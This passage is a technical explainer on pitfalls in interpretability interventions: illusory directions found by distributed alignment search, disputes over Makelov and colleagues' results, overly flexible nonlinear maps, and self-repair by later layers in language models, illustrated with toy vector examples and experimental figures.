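Suppose the word for a fruit has the vector (2, 1), the word for a tool has (−2, 1), and the later layers output only the second number. The first number separates fruits from tools but has no effect on the output, so Makelov and colleagues would call it disconnected. Changing the second number would change the output, but it is the same for both words, so they would call it dormant. The output is 1 for both words, so it does not depend on whether the word names a fruit or a tool.

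Now copy only the part of the fruit's vector that lies along the diagonal v = (1, 1)/√2 into the tool's vector:

new vector = tool + (v · fruit − v · tool) v.

The two dot products are 3/√2 and −1/√2, so the edit adds (4/√2)v = (2, 2). The result is (0, 3), and the output rises from 1 to 3. The dot products differ because of the first number, but the edit adds part of that difference to the second.

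| What is copied from the fruit | Tool's new vector | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−2, 1) | 1 |
| First number | (2, 1) | 1 |
| Second number | (−2, 1) | 1 |
| Part along (1, 1) | (0, 3) | 3 |
| Part along (1, −1) | (0, −1) | −1 |
| Whole vector | (2, 1) | 1 |

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences such as "Mary and John were thirsty, so John handed a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". They looked for a direction that encoded which name came first, using distributed alignment search (DAS). DAS trains a direction so that copying the activation along it from one run to another changes the output as a hypothesis predicts. They applied DAS inside a feed-forward block that earlier work had found unimportant for this task, and in the residual stream just after that block.

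The table gives the reduction in GPT-2's preference for the correct name. At 100% the preference is gone on average, and above 100% the model tends to prefer the wrong name.

| Place | Learned direction | Learned direction without its disconnected part | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward block | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

In the feed-forward block, most of the effect depended on the part of the direction that the block's output weights map to zero. Copying the block's whole internal vector slightly strengthened the preference for the correct name. In the residual stream, all three edits had similar effects, so Makelov and colleagues consider that direction genuine. Every direction there matters to some later component, so they counted a direction as disconnected if it did not affect the three attention heads that copy the name. They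 also found a direction with an even stronger effect in a block whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. Repeating a search on random weights is therefore a useful check on any method that learns where to intervene.

### Is it really an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed DAS, object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the test can reject a correct explanation. They use a toy network from Makelov and colleagues' paper, in which an input x produces the hidden vector (x, 0, x) and the output is twice the second number plus the third, which equals x. Only the third number carries the input to the output, so (0, 0, 1) is the right direction. Copying it from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. Removing the direction's disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Wu and colleagues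 calculate that copying along this remainder raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, which is 20% of the original increase.

But this calculation uses a vector of length 0.45, and the copying formula requires a length of 1. Rescaling the vector removes the discrepancy, although Wu and colleagues expect it to make the discrepancy worse. Copying along (0, 0.89, 0.45) gives an output of 5, so the right direction passes the test. The illusory direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also passes, because the toy network has only one output number and removing the disconnected part leaves the same direction in both cases. The example therefore shows that the test cannot distinguish good from bad directions in this network, but it does not show that the test fails in GPT-2, where the feed-forward block has 768 outputs.

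Wu and colleagues also argue that the effect in GPT-2 was too small to matter, because the learned direction made the model choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases. They point out that if a model's probability for the correct name fell from 0.505 to 0.5025, its preference would shrink by about 50%, but it would still choose that name. But GPT-2's average preference was about 3.5 logits, so a 46.7% reduction is roughly 1.6 logits. Makelov and colleagues reasonably reply that three components with effects this size would change the answer.

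Their criticism of a second experiment is more convincing. In it, Makelov and colleagues made GPT-2 XL answer with the wrong fact, such as another landmark's location, but trained each direction on a single pair of facts. This training may only find a direction that produces the other run's answer, and that direction would probably not work for other facts. Testing on new examples would reveal this. Makelov and colleagues ran such a test in the experiment with names, using different names and sentence templates.

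Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion" because they think these directions show something real about how a network can respond. Both sides can be right. But the comparison with the whole vector matters more than the label for deciding whether the output normally depends on a concept at a given place. In the feed-forward block, that comparison showed no sign of dependence.

### Why a part can have more effect than the whole

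Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) show in *Whose Effect Is It?* that the problem is more general. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts of a vector add up to the effect of the whole. In the fruit and tool table, copying along (1, 1) raises the output by 2 and copying along (1, −1) lowers it by 2, so copying the whole vector leaves the output unchanged. A part therefore has more effect than the whole exactly when the rest of the vector changes the output in the opposite direction.

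Suppose the output responds to a single direction, which makes an angle θ with the average difference between the two runs' vectors. The largest effect that copying any one direction can have, divided by the effect of copying the whole vector, is then

½ × (1 + 1/cos θ).

At 60° the best direction has 1.5 times the effect of the whole vector, and at 80° about 3.4 times. As the angle approaches 90°, the whole vector's effect approaches zero and the ratio grows without limit.

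DAS usually trains with an objective that keeps rewarding larger effects, so it tends to find these directions. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, intervening on a learned direction at the last layer shifted the model's choice between "great" and "terrible" after a film review 3.0 times as much as replacing the whole review did. Tanyel and Ayvaz then changed only the objective, training the direction to match the effect of replacing the review. Across fourteen models, this brought the learned effects close to that target. So a larger effect is not in itself evidence that a method has isolated a concept better.

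Copying the whole vector at the same place is a good check because it involves no training, but it isn't a perfect standard. In Pythia-410M, copying whole vectors at only two words of a review had about 120% of the effect of replacing the entire review. A run that mixes vectors from two reviews can push the output further than either review would alone.

### Maps that fit any network

Some researchers test whether a network follows a particular algorithm. They map parts of its vectors to the algorithm's variables, change those parts, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Sutter and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be any nonlinear function, almost any network can be matched to almost any algorithm.

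For example, suppose a network outputs whether the sum of two numbers is even, and we suspect that it first computes whether each number is odd. Suppose also that each of the four combinations of odd and even produces its own vector at some layer. A nonlinear map can then be a lookup table that labels these four vectors. To change the first number from even to odd while keeping the second even, we look up the vector for "odd, even" and insert it. The network then continues as it would have with that input, so its answer changes as predicted.

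The edit always replaces the entire vector, so it works however the network reaches its answer, and the experiment tests only whether the network gets the sum right. A competing hypothesis, that the layer represents whether the two numbers are both odd or both even, would pass just as easily with different labels in the table.

Restricting the map allows the test to fail. If the map must be linear, for example, we can require that changing the first number from even to odd always adds the same vector. The step from "even, even" to "odd, even" must then equal the step from "even, odd" to "odd, odd". Many arrangements of the four vectors lack this property, so finding it is informative.

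Allowing only linear maps also assumes that networks encode concepts linearly, so a network that uses a concept but encodes it nonlinearly would fail the test. Linear maps can overfit too, because many different maps can fit a few examples in thousands of dimensions. Tanyel and Ayvaz report that Sutter and colleagues found that interventions based on a linear map sometimes matched the algorithm's answers more often than the network itself got the task right, which suggests that the map had partly learned the task. Researchers therefore need to choose the type of map in advance and test the fitted map on new inputs.

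### Later layers that offset the edit

A correct edit may have no effect if the model has the same information elsewhere, as in the toy network with two copies of a concept. Later components can also compensate for the edit, which researchers call self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found examples in a 7-billion-parameter language model completing factual statements. When they replaced the output of one attention layer with its output from another prompt, a later attention layer contributed more to the original answer.

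Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair for individual attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer. A head's direct effect is the amount that its output adds to the correct token's logit, leaving aside anything that later components do with it. Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5, but replacing its output with output from unrelated text lowers the logit by only 0.2. Later components have then made up the other 0.3:

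self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect = −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Researchers have found self-repair in several families of models, including Pythia-1B on a million tokens of ordinary text. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it more than compensated for the removed attention head, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

Part of the explanation is the rescaling step before the output, which divides the final vector by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head's output tends to shorten the vector, so everything that remains counts for more. If r is the old length divided by the new one,

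change in logit = (r − 1) × original logit + r × change in direct effect.

Suppose the original logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.3, and removing the head makes the rescaling factor r equal to 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.2 − 0.306 ≈ −0.11 instead of −0.3, so about two thirds of the head's effect seems to disappear although no other component has responded. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling accounts for roughly 30%. They treat this figure as a rough indication, and describe it in one place as a share of the head's direct effect and in another as a share of the self-repair.

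Removing a component can also understate its contribution if a later component normally cancels part of it. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later component subtracts 0.7 in response, removing the head also removes the subtraction, and the logit falls by only 0.3. *Copy Suppression* (2023) describes two heads in GPT-2 Small that cancel earlier contributions in this way. They account for 39% of the self-repair that follows the removal of the three heads that copy the name in the Mary and John task.

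Some cancellation happens without any intervention. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer's addition tended to point partly against the previous layer's, with an average cosine of about −0.2. If both additions had the same length, the second would cancel a fifth of the first. The pattern was absent early in the OLMo models' training and developed later. It did not occur in GPT-2, so it cannot explain the self-repair in that model.

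Patrawala and colleagues suggest that steering often needs very strong edits because later layers partly cancel them. This is plausible, since they also report that a layer corrects more when the previous layer adds more, but the next layer reinforces some directions instead of cancelling them. If they are right, choosing the strength of an edit is difficult, because later layers may partly cancel a weak edit, while a strong one may create vectors the model doesn't normally encounter.

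Rushing and Nanda recommend replacing a component's output with its output on other text rather than with zeros, because zeros can change the vector's length considerably. Researchers can also keep the rescaling factor at its original value during the edit. Neither precaution deals with extra copies of a concept. The best check for those is to edit several sites at once. Lasri and colleagues blocked the indirect routes from a noun to its verb as well as the direct one, which reduced BERT's accuracy much more than blocking the direct route alone. Editing more sites also does more general damage, so the random-direction control should include edits of the same size at the same sites.
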